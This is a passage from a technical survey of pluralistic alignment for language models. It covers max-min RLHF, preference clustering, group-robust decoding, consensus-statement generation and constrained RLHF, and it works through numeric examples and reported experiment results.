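| Start | | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 | B | 0.01, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 2 | A | 0.15, 0.15, 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 | B | 0.00, 0.62, 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Smaller steps make the swings smaller, but each step still aims at x or y, because neither group likes z best.

The developer can fix this by training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards and gradually shifting weight toward the worse-off group, as in group DRO. With equal weights, z scores 0.65 and the other two responses score 0.5 each. One step of the same size from the same start then raises A's reward to 0.60 and B's to 0.55. As B's weight rises toward 7/11, y's score gets closer to z's, and the average of the policies over many small steps approaches the max-min lottery.

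### Film reviews and simulated users

In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, MaxMin-RLHF produced film reviews that were both positive, as 80% of the simulated users wanted, and short, as the other 20% wanted. A sentiment classifier made the majority's choices, and the minority chose the shorter review. Because one review can be both positive and short, the result shows that the method can satisfy a neglected preference when doing so doesn't make the majority worse off.

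The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open instruction-following model, with GPT-4 playing the users, as in the earlier test of reward models. It had three pairs of groups, with 30 training users in each group. EM sorted every user correctly by the fourth round. To test the trained models, Chakraborty and colleagues used 50 prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the original Tulu2-7B's, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, with group A's figure before group B's. The ratios give the number of A users per B user in the pooled data.

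| What A and B want | MaxMin | Pooled 1:1 | Pooled 2:1 | Pooled 6:1 | Pooled 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for a child / only for specialists | 57.50 / 60.00 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 55.11 / 45.08 |
| Concise / very informative | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 53.96 / 45.98 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 55.56 / 48.89 | 58.06 / 46.67 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

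A figure below 50% means the group was better off with the original model. In the last pair (the P3 dataset), the 6:1 pooled model did about as well as MaxMin for the friendly group but left the unfriendly group worse off than before training.

The comparison with the 6:1 model probably overstates MaxMin's advantage, because the paper describes clustering only for an even mix of users. The 1:1 pooled model is a fairer comparison, and MaxMin beat it by 1.9 and 2.9 points on P3. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so neither difference means much on its own. It is more convincing that group B did better under MaxMin than under every pooled model in all three pairs.

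The groups' wishes were also less opposed than they look. Their win rates under MaxMin add up to 113%, but would add up to 100% if every answer that pleased one group displeased the other. If GPT-4 judged the same answers for both groups, and we ignore ties, at least 13% of them beat the original model's for both. Some were probably just better answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how MaxMin would divide satisfaction between two groups with nothing in common, or among more than two groups.

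### Sorting real people into groups

Clustering is harder when people are less consistent than these simulated users. In the running example, a member of A who follows the Bradley–Terry formula chooses x over y only 73% of the time. If each person supplies one such comparison, MaxMin-RLHF's rule puts 27% of people in the wrong group, even with perfect reward models. Since A has 80% of the users, 60% of the people in B's cluster would belong to A. With five comparisons per person, 36% of B's cluster would still belong to A. The cluster's reward model would then learn a mixture of A's and B's preferences, and max-min training would protect that mixture instead of what B wants.

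Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assign people to groups by probability instead. Their method, EM-DPO, estimates the probability that user i belongs to group g as

γ_ig = a_g · P_g(i's choices) / Σ_k a_k · P_k(i's choices),

where a_g is the group's estimated share of users and P_g is the probability of those choices under the group's model. Someone who chose y once would count as 60% A and 40% B. Each group's model then trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by these probabilities.

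The developer still has to choose the number of groups. If there are too few, a minority is merged into a larger cluster, and the guaranteed minimum applies only to that cluster's average. If there are too many, a tiny cluster may have the lowest estimated reward only because its reward model is poor, and max-min training will then optimize for that model's errors. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which also argues for keeping groups separate during reward learning, uses fixed clusters and leaves adaptive clustering to future work.

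A developer can't identify the groups from only one two-way comparison per person, because two groups with opposite preferences can produce the same data as users who are all indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice per person among three responses can be enough. Suppose half of users value three responses at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. When people choose among all three, only 12% pick the middle response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. The general result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the responses vary enough. The developer can then learn how common each kind of preference is, but not which kind a particular person has.

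Forcing people to choose between two options can also make it look as though they belong to different groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from judgements, such as ties, that a two-way choice can't record.

Using demographic labels avoids clustering, but people with the same label often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Agreement about toxicity within six groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model trained for women or for conservatives would therefore describe an average that many members don't share.

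### Small groups and shared features

A separate reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, so its error shrinks roughly as 1/√N_g, where N_g is the number of comparisons from group g. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used. The minority did worse when its share was smaller.

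SharedRep-RLHF gives all the reward models a common layer of K features. Everyone's comparisons train the features, and each group has its own K weights for combining them. A small group's comparisons therefore have to fit only a few weights. The policy objective is still max-min, with an extra penalty for responses whose rewards are uncertain.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that every group's error now shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the size of the whole dataset. This can't be true without further conditions, because the data contain no information about the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons. Sharing features reduces the amount of data a small group needs, but the group still needs some.

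The tests used film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. For the maths problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity, and the minority to explanations built around guiding questions. The table shows average scores under MaxMin-RLHF and then SharedRep-RLHF. The majority's scores come from the longer version of the paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025).

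| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, minority | Reviews, majority | Maths, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.445 → 0.693 | 0.239 → 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.670 | 0.137 → 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.592 → 0.767 | 0.194 → 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 → 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.523 → 0.750 | 0.296 → 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true scores gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so SharedRep-RLHF closes part of the gap. On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF helps both groups, which both prefer brevity. On maths, it does worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority supplies 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then has enough comparisons to train its own reward model. Chance may also play a part, since MaxMin-RLHF's maths score falls from 0.239 to 0.137 as the minority's share grows from 1% to 5%, even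 though more data should help.

A third test, on conversations with an assistant, is less favourable than its summary suggests. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness, and the majority had the lower scores. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The paper reports this as a gain for the minority, but the result is worse by the max-min objective because the lowest group score fell. The scores came from two existing reward models whose zero points are not comparable, so it is unclear which group was worse off.

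Mukherjee and colleagues argue that restricting rewards to a linear form makes them comparable between groups. This gives the scores a common zero by assumption, without evidence of how satisfied people are. Their analysis of how much data max-min training needs has a similar weakness, because it identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal policy is the most random. But adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is worst-off without changing any group's ideal policy.

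*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) keeps a single reward model but adds group-fairness constraints to its training. It treats each comparison as a classification problem, which the model gets right if it scores the chosen response higher. But equal accuracy across groups does not guarantee anyone a minimum. If two groups always make opposite choices, a single reward model can be equally accurate for both only by being right half the time.

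### Sums, products and minimums

Max-min is only one way to combine separate rewards. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer knows which party made each comparison. Its method estimates the parties' rewards from shared features, then chooses the policy with the highest sum, product (Nash welfare) or minimum of the parties' utilities. To allow for estimation error, it judges each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data. A party with few comparisons has a wider range of plausible utilities, so its lowest plausible utility can be lower, which can give it more priority under the minimum rule. The paper proves bounds on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one.

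In Zhong and colleagues' motivating example, half the population values three responses at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the responses. They say that with separate rewards, maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two groups' rewards selects the middle response, which gives everyone 1/2. That is true if the policy must give one fixed response. But if policies are judged by expected reward, a coin toss between the first and third responses does equally well on both objectives, because it also gives each group an expected 1/2.

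The product also depends on whether each party or each person counts equally. If A and B count as two equal parties, the product selects the compromise z every time, which gives A a utility of 0.7 and B a utility of 0.6. If each person counts equally, x gets a third of the probability because A has 80% of the people, and B's utility drops to 0.4.

### A group that no policy can please

Suppose a third group, C, dislikes everything the model can write and values x, y and z at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11. C is the worst-off group under almost any reasonable policy, so the max-min objective puts nearly all the probability on y. This raises C's value by only 0.01 or 0.02 and leaves A with little more than C.

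Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimizing the largest regret. A group's regret is

expected reward from the group's own best policy − expected reward from the shared policy.

C's regret never exceeds 0.02, so the best policy depends only on the trade-off between A and B. It is again to choose y with probability 1/11 and z with probability 10/11, which gives A and B a regret of 0.364 each.

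This method doesn't need separate reward models. EM-DPO produces one policy for each group, and the DPO formula recovers a group's reward from its policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when one expected reward is subtracted from the other. Training the shared policy then alternates between three steps:

1. Train with DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting user i's by Σ_g w_g γ_ig, where w_g is the current weight of group g.
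2. Estimate each group's regret.
3. Set each w_g in proportion to exp(step size × regret).

Every group keeps some weight, which avoids the abrupt flips of MaxMin-RLHF. Chidambaram and colleagues call this a lightweight approximation, since the exact method would have to generate responses continually and keep every group's model in memory. They have guarantees for a version that only combines the groups' own policies. But if A's policy always answers x and B's always answers y, no combination produces z, and the lowest utility can't exceed 0.5.

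Regret is still sensitive to the scale of the scores. Doubling B's scores makes B's regret look larger, so the policy raises y's probability to 1/3. B's real utility rises from 0.636 to 0.733, and A's falls to 0.467. Under max-min on raw scores, the same doubling cut B's utility to 0.4.

### Misreporting to look worst-off

People who understand the objective can exploit this sensitivity. Under max-min training, B benefits from looking less satisfied than it is. Suppose its members choose as if all their utilities were half as large, so they pick y over x 62% of the time instead of 73%. If B's lowest score stays at zero, the reward model learns 0, 0.5 and 0.3 for x, y and z. The max-min lottery then gives y a probability of 4/9 and z 5/9. B's real utility rises from 0.636 to 0.778, while A's falls to 0.389. B's members only had to answer less consistently, which would be hard to distinguish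 from ordinary carelessness. Under minimax regret, they would gain by exaggerating instead.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The method of Zhong and colleagues is not strategyproof either when it maximizes total utility. In the worst case, one labeler can ruin that method's result by overstating a preference about a feature no one cares about.

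Making a method strategyproof can also lower average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two responses. Each of these rules serves some populations very badly.

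They propose a compromise that estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. The method then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. If the policy can adjust every feature independently, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeler supplies more comparisons. However, this method aims for a high average, and the median is a poor basis for guaranteeing a minimum. When 80% of labelers want short answers, the median labeler wants short answers, whatever the other 20% report. The median resists manipulation because extreme reports barely move it, but this also keeps a genuine minority from influencing it.

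## Floors enforced while the model generates text

Max-min training changes a model's parameters, so the developer must retrain it whenever the groups or their preferences change. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and control decoding, the process that turns its probabilities into text. The system can compare several finished responses and return the one with the highest minimum score across groups, or it can steer a single response as the model generates it.

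### Keeping the response with the highest minimum

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to several reward models by scoring each response with every model and returning the response whose lowest score is highest.

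In the running example, the lower of the two groups' utilities is 0 for the short answer x, 0 for the derivation y and 0.6 for the compromise z, so the rule returns z whenever it is among the sampled responses. If the model writes each response a third of the time, z appears at least once in 16 samples 99.8% of the time. If the model writes z only 2% of the time, that falls to 28%.

Suppose three groups' scores are independent. A random response beats any one group's median half the time, so it beats all three medians with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The chance that none of 16 responses does so is (7/8)^16 = 0.12, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one does. With ten groups, the chance for each response falls to 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at least one of 16 responses beats all ten medians is less than 2%. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 2,400 responses.

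Beating the median response for each of three groups is also a modest floor. If the system samples 16 responses and picks the one whose lowest rank among the three groups is highest, then half the time its choice is at least as good as 65% of the model's responses for every group. If a single group picked its own favorite of the 16, that figure would be 96%.

Real groups' scores are rarely independent, so the next table assumes that the three scores follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair.

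| Correlation between groups | Chance that one response beats all three medians | Chance that at least one of 16 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 99% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 88% |
| −0.25 | 6.5% | 66% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |

When the correlation between each pair of the three groups' scores is −0.5, the scores always add up to zero when measured in standard deviations from their averages, so they can't all be above average, however many samples the model generates. With two groups, the chance that both scores are above average reaches zero only when one group's scores are the exact reverse of the other's.

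Larger samples also give the system more chances to pick a response that a reward model overrates. In an experiment on school maths problems, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found that the chosen response's score kept rising with N, while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

### Solving for group weights during generation

Best-of-N wastes effort on responses that start badly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, instead choose the text one block at a time. Their method, RMOD, needs a value function for each group, which is a small network that predicts from unfinished text what the finished response will score. For each block, RMOD takes four steps:

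1. Draw K possible continuations from the reference model, each B tokens long. (A token is a word or part of one.)
2. Predict every group's final score for each continuation.
3. Find the group weights that are least favourable to the policy.
4. Append the continuation with the highest weighted score.

The third step comes from a max-min game. Let v_g(b) be group g's predicted score after block b. The policy maximizes the lowest expected v_g minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. For fixed weights w_g, the solution has the same exponential form as in ordinary preference training. Substituting it back removes the policy from the problem and leaves

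minimize over w: log Σ_b π₀(b) · exp(Σ_g w_g v_g(b) / β).

This function is convex and has only one unknown per group, so a few rounds of gradient descent can approximate the solution. At the exact solution, every group with a positive weight has the same expected score, and any group with zero weight has an expected score at least that high.

If x, y and z are single blocks with equal probability under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the weights are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. The exact policy gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.13, 0.19 and 0.68, and both groups expect 0.60. Training on the average with the same penalty gave B only 0.14.

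To save time, RMOD takes the block with the highest weighted score instead of drawing from this lottery. In the example that block is always z, so the shortcut does no harm. But if the sample held only x and y, in equal numbers, the exact policy would use each half the time, while RMOD would pick one and leave a group with nothing. The published weight update also multiplies each sampled block by its probability under the reference model, even though likely blocks already appear more often in the sample, so a single likely block can dominate the weights.

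Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 16 candidates for each block of 16 tokens. Their "groups" were two qualities of a response, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored responses to 1,024 prompts on both. A method won on a prompt if its lower score was higher than the reference model's lower score.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
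| RMOD | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Block-by-block decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Best-of-16, helpfulness only | 58.5% | 1.0 |
| Best-of-16, equal weights | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| Best-of-16, highest minimum | 52.6% | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Solving for the weights adds less than 5% to the time, but decoding by blocks takes about ten times as long as generating one response. RMOD's gain in win rate over equal weights is 1.5 points, about one standard error for this many prompts. Its advantage is clearer on the reward models it was designed to optimize, where its worst-case reward was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for equal weights. In one example, the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body. With equal weights, its answer scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. With RMOD, it explained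 why ugliness is subjective and suggested where to find support, scoring 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness.

Of the decoding methods in the table, the plain max-min version of best-of-N did worst. Its win rate rose to 54.2% with eight samples, then fell to 52.6% with sixteen. Son and colleagues blame the harmlessness reward model, because choosing by harmlessness alone also did worse with more samples. Choosing by the lowest score is especially vulnerable to a faulty reward model, because that one model can determine the choice regardless of the other models' scores.

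Shorter blocks generally helped on these prompts. With only four candidates per 16-token block, RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on whole responses. On another dataset, the gains were largest with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens, perhaps because value functions are poor at distinguishing very short continuations. With up to ten objectives, drawn from human values such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD did better than equal weights, but both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

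### Fixed thresholds and disagreeing raters

A developer may prefer to set a minimum and then maximize something else, as most of the student groups did behind the veil of ignorance. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) presents SITAlign, a method that does this during decoding by maximizing one reward subject to thresholds on the expected values of the others. At each step, SITAlign samples a few likely next tokens, completes the text from each to estimate the final rewards, and gives extra weight to any reward that would otherwise miss its threshold.

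SITAlign's harmlessness threshold was chosen using a reward model that scored responses from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so a higher score would bring little benefit. With a harmlessness threshold in place, SITAlign beat an earlier decoding method by 22.3% in win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

The thresholds are targets more than guarantees. Finding the exact weights at every token would take too long, so SITAlign estimates them with a formula based on a quadratic approximation. The paper's error bound applies to a single total combining the main reward and the constraints, so a high main reward can make up for a missed threshold. Some thresholds are also impossible to meet, such as 0.65 for both groups in the running example, which no shared lottery can give.

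Both methods need a separate reward model for each group or quality. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use the spread of individual ratings instead. If R is the rating that a random person would give a response, DARC picks the candidate with the highest

−(1/k) · log E[exp(−kR)].

As k grows from near zero, this value moves from the average rating toward the lowest. It also equals the worst-case average when an adversary can change the mix of raters, subject to a KL penalty. In the running example, the choice switches from x to z when k passes about 1.23. Smaller groups need a larger k, because each person's term is weighted by how common their view is.

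The researchers tested DARC on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, using one set of raters to choose the responses and another to evaluate them. The best variant takes the candidates whose scores on the formula are nearly tied and returns the one that raters disagree about least.

| | Highest average rating | DARC |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all prompts | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Average rating, worst 10% of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |
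| Average rating, most disputed fifth of prompts | 7.62 | 8.34 |

The second row covers the worst-performing prompts rather than the worst-served people, so one group of raters could still be unhappy across all prompts. DARC's substitute for human raters is even less direct, because it rewords a response several times and treats changes in a reward model's score as a sign of disagreement. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with real disagreement and added only 2–3% to the running time with eight or more rewordings. But it can miss a minority's firm dislike of a response, because the score can stay the same however the system rewords it.

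### Searching for a consensus statement

Some systems write one statement for a group whose members have each explained their views. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A participant's utility for a statement is the log-probability their model gives it, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The system can therefore compute everyone's utility for an unfinished statement without training value functions.

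Their beam search works as follows:

1. Extend each of the w partial statements kept so far with several likely next tokens.
2. Add up each participant's log-probabilities for every extension.
3. Keep the w extensions with the highest minimum and repeat.

The model then edits the finished statement, and the edited version is not guaranteed to keep the same minimum. The search can also discard the best statement early. Suppose one opening gives two participants totals of −1 and −3, and another gives both −2. A beam of width 1 keeps the second opening because its minimum is higher, even if the first would have ended at −4 for both participants and the second ends at −6 for both.

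The main test used three debates with Llama 3.1 8B. It measured each statement by its perplexity for the participant it suited least. A perplexity of 2.87 means this participant's model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/2.87, or 35%, so lower is better. The second test used five debates with Gemma 2 9B and added two outside checks, perplexity under Llama and GPT-4.1's ranking of six methods on each participant's behalf. The table gives the worst rank assigned for any participant. Best-of-N here means the version that picks the statement with the highest minimum.

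| Method | First test | Second test, Gemma scores | Second test, Llama scores | Worst rank out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking ahead 3 or 4 tokens | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best-of-4 (first test) or best-of-5 | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best-of-50 | not tested | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |

Beam search easily beat best-of-N in the first test, where the same model wrote and scored the statements and best-of-N had only four samples. In the second test it lost to best-of-50 on every measure, and under Llama's scores it lost even to best-of-5. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 raised its perplexity under Gemma from 7.84 to 12.56. Much of its success in the first test may therefore come from finding text to which one particular model assigns high probability. Blair and Larson also describe the correlation between likelihood and approval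 as somewhat low in data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each, although it rose as the model was given more of each person's opinion.

### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson have a guarantee for a lottery over statements. They list the possible statements, find the lottery that maximizes the product of the participants' expected utilities (Nash welfare), and convert it into probabilities for each token. This lottery is in the core, which means no coalition would prefer another lottery if the utilities from that lottery were multiplied by the coalition's share of the population. Blair and Larson prove nothing about the minimum that beam search reaches.

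The conversion only requires adding up probabilities. After the text so far, the next token's probability is

total probability of statements that continue with that token / total probability of statements that begin with the text so far.

If the lottery gives "fund the buses" a probability of 1/3, "fund the trains" 1/6 and "cut taxes" 1/2, the model starts with "fund" half the time and, after "fund the", chooses "buses" two times out of three. Choosing each token this way reproduces the lottery exactly.

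Ordinary text has too many possible statements for the full calculation. With three choices per token, there are 81 statements of four tokens but about 3.5 billion of twenty. Blair and Larson therefore choose several tokens at a time and consider only a shortened list of statements. The core guarantee then holds only against alternatives on that list, and there is no limit to how much welfare can be lost. If two people both value a discarded statement at 0.9 and the only remaining one at 0.01, the product of their values falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, although the lottery is still in the core for the shortened list.

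Stopping the optimization early does less damage. For a lottery p, let the gap be the largest value of Σ u_i(statement)/u_i(p) over all listed statements, minus the number of participants n. The gap is zero at the exact solution. By the averaging argument given earlier for core stability, the scaled utilities of a coalition's members can't all exceed their current utilities by more than a factor of 1 + gap/n. The system can compute the gap to bound how far p is from the core of its list.

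The choice of utility is a bigger weakness. For lotteries, a statement's utility is its probability under the participant's model, and that probability shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token statement has about a thousand times the utility of a 30-token one. The guarantee holds for these utilities, but people don't value short statements that much more.

### The Habermas machine's vote

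The Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, also writes statements for groups, but it chooses among them by voting. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, a fine-tuned language model writes 16 statements, another model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system keeps the winner. It does this four times. The participants then rank the four winners themselves, and a second vote picks the final statement.

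Both votes use the Schulze rule, which counts how many voters prefer each statement in every pair. A statement that beats every rival by a majority wins, so a slight majority can impose a statement that everyone else ranks last. If majorities form a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories, with each chain ranked by its narrowest win.

Chooi and colleagues propose choosing from the proportional veto core, in which a coalition can veto a share of the alternatives equal to its share of voters. Their algorithm needs only two operations. A generative query returns a random statement from the language model, and a least-favourite query returns the statement on a list that one voter likes least. The algorithm draws a set of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes that voter's least favourite until one statement remains.

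The result lies in an approximate core with a margin of ε. A coalition with a share α of voters can veto only a share α − ε of the statements, so at ε = 0.1 a group of 30% can veto 20% and a group of 10% can veto nothing. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs (1/ε²) · log(1/(εδ)) queries of each type, up to a constant factor. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the full formula gives about 10,800 statements and the same number of least-favourite answers, however large the population is.

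No algorithm can improve much on 1/ε² samples. Suppose half the voters prefer one statement, half prefer another, and the language model writes one of them slightly more than half the time. Only the more common statement is in the core, and identifying it is like working out which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. Producing a suitable statement is much easier than recognizing one. At ε = 0.1, for example, thirty random statements have a 95% chance of including one from the approximate core.

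People would find it hard to pick their least favourite from thousands of statements. The algorithm can use two-way comparisons instead, but 10,800 statements would require about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the answers, and the guarantee would apply to the predicted preferences.

### Voting rules and statements written by a language model

A much smaller sample worked well in simulations. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 100 statements and rank them from the viewpoints of 100 invented people. Each method used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers calculated the smallest ε at which the chosen statement is in the core for all 100 people. An ε of zero is best, and 0.28 is as bad as everyone preferring 28% of the statements to the chosen one. They also asked GPT to write its own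 compromise, with varying amounts of information, and repeated that test with only conservative voters.

| Method | Abortion, mixed voters | Trust in institutions, mixed voters | Abortion, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | not reported |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | not reported |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0128 | not reported |
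| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0200 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, also given 20 statements and their rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0095 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, told the topic and given 20 voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.0105 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 | 0.1751 |

The veto rule does best, as expected when it is judged by its own criterion. Schulze's figure on abortion is about 13 times higher than the veto rule's, but it is only 0.01, the weight of one statement in the set. So these simulations don't show minorities faring very badly under Schulze, even though the rule permits it.

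GPT's compromises were reasonable for a mixed population but much worse for conservative voters on abortion. When GPT was given only the topic, nothing indicated that the voters were conservative. But even when it was given descriptions of 20 of them, its figure was still about 80 times the veto rule's. On the other five topics, the figure with descriptions stayed below 0.01. Compromises written by a model may suit the general public but fail a particular group of users.

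The veto core also depends on how often the model writes each kind of response. In the running example, if the model writes x 15% of the time and splits the rest evenly between y and z, the core contains only z. If it writes each a third of the time, the core contains only x, and B gets 0.

A system that can show people several statements doesn't have to find a single compromise. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) divides a word limit among statements in proportion to the number of people each represents. If nine people out of ten share an opinion, statements of that opinion get 90 words out of 100 and the tenth person's view gets 10. The guarantee weakens gradually when the language model predicts preferences inaccurately or fails to find the best statement. A coalition then has to be larger, or have more to gain, before the method is certain to represent it.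 In tests on drug reviews and proposals for improving a city, the method beat four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality.

### Decoding compared with training

A floor enforced during decoding applies to each prompt separately, with the advantages and drawbacks described in the section on Rawls. The system can also check the candidates' scores before anyone sees the answer, whereas a trained policy gives no warning when it misses the floor. If no candidate reaches the floor, the system can draw more. In the example with three independent groups, finding one that does takes eight draws on average.

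The developer can change the groups or thresholds without retraining the language model, though RMOD would need a new value function for a new group. The extra computation is repeated for every answer. Son and colleagues avoided this by training the model on 16,000 of RMOD's responses. The resulting model kept a worst-case win rate of 57.9% at the speed of ordinary generation, but it no longer compares candidates for each prompt.

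Best-of-N can only return a response that the model produces. If the model writes a given response with probability p, it appears among N samples with probability at most Np, so best-of-16 can return a one-in-a-thousand compromise at most 1.6% of the time. Max-min training could make that compromise the usual answer. Choosing block by block loosens this limit, because small changes add up over a long response, but each choice then depends on a prediction made from unfinished text.

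The two approaches also work together. Zou and colleagues applied DARC to a model that had already undergone preference training designed for noisy labels. The average human rating barely changed, from 8.17 to 8.15, while the average for the worst 10% of prompts rose from 7.20 to 7.60.

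## Testing whether a floor holds for new users

Max-min training, group DRO and best-of-N decoding all aim for a high minimum, but using them does not prove that users get one. An objective is what the developer optimizes on the available data, while a guarantee is a claim about people outside those data, with a stated chance of being wrong. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in work on rare harmful outputs, where some researchers train a model on its worst outcomes and others compute statistical upper limits on the losses it will cause in use.

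Four gaps separate a good result in training from a floor for new users:

- **Reward-model error.** In the running example, the max-min lottery gives group B, who want the full derivation y, a utility of 0.636. If the reward model has overrated the compromise z for B, and its true utility is 0.4 instead of 0.6, B gets only 0.45.
- **Too few users in small groups.** If utilities within a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average taken over 20 members has a standard error of 0.07.
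- **Groups nobody named.** A floor on B's average can hide members of B who get far less.
- **Changes after training.** A floor on a group's average over all prompts holds only for the mix of prompts the developer assumed, and what users want can change too.

### Writing the floor as a constraint

A developer who knows how high the floor should be can make it a constraint. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, fit one reward, r₁, to comparisons by the main population and another, r₂, to comparisons by a protected group. They then solve

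maximize expected r₁ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to expected r₂ ≥ J,

where J is the floor. The standard tool for this is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on the protected group's reward. For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same exponential form as in ordinary preference training:

π(t | s) is proportional to π₀(t | s) · exp([r₁(s, t) + λr₂(s, t)]/β).

The protected group's expected reward never falls as λ rises, so the developer only has to find the λ at which that reward reaches J. In the running example, r₁ is the average utility of all users, B is the protected group, β is 0.1, and the reference model is uniform.

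| λ | Probabilities of x, y, z | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77, 0.00, 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.50, 0.01, 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 0.43 | 0.19, 0.04, 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.12, 0.05, 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

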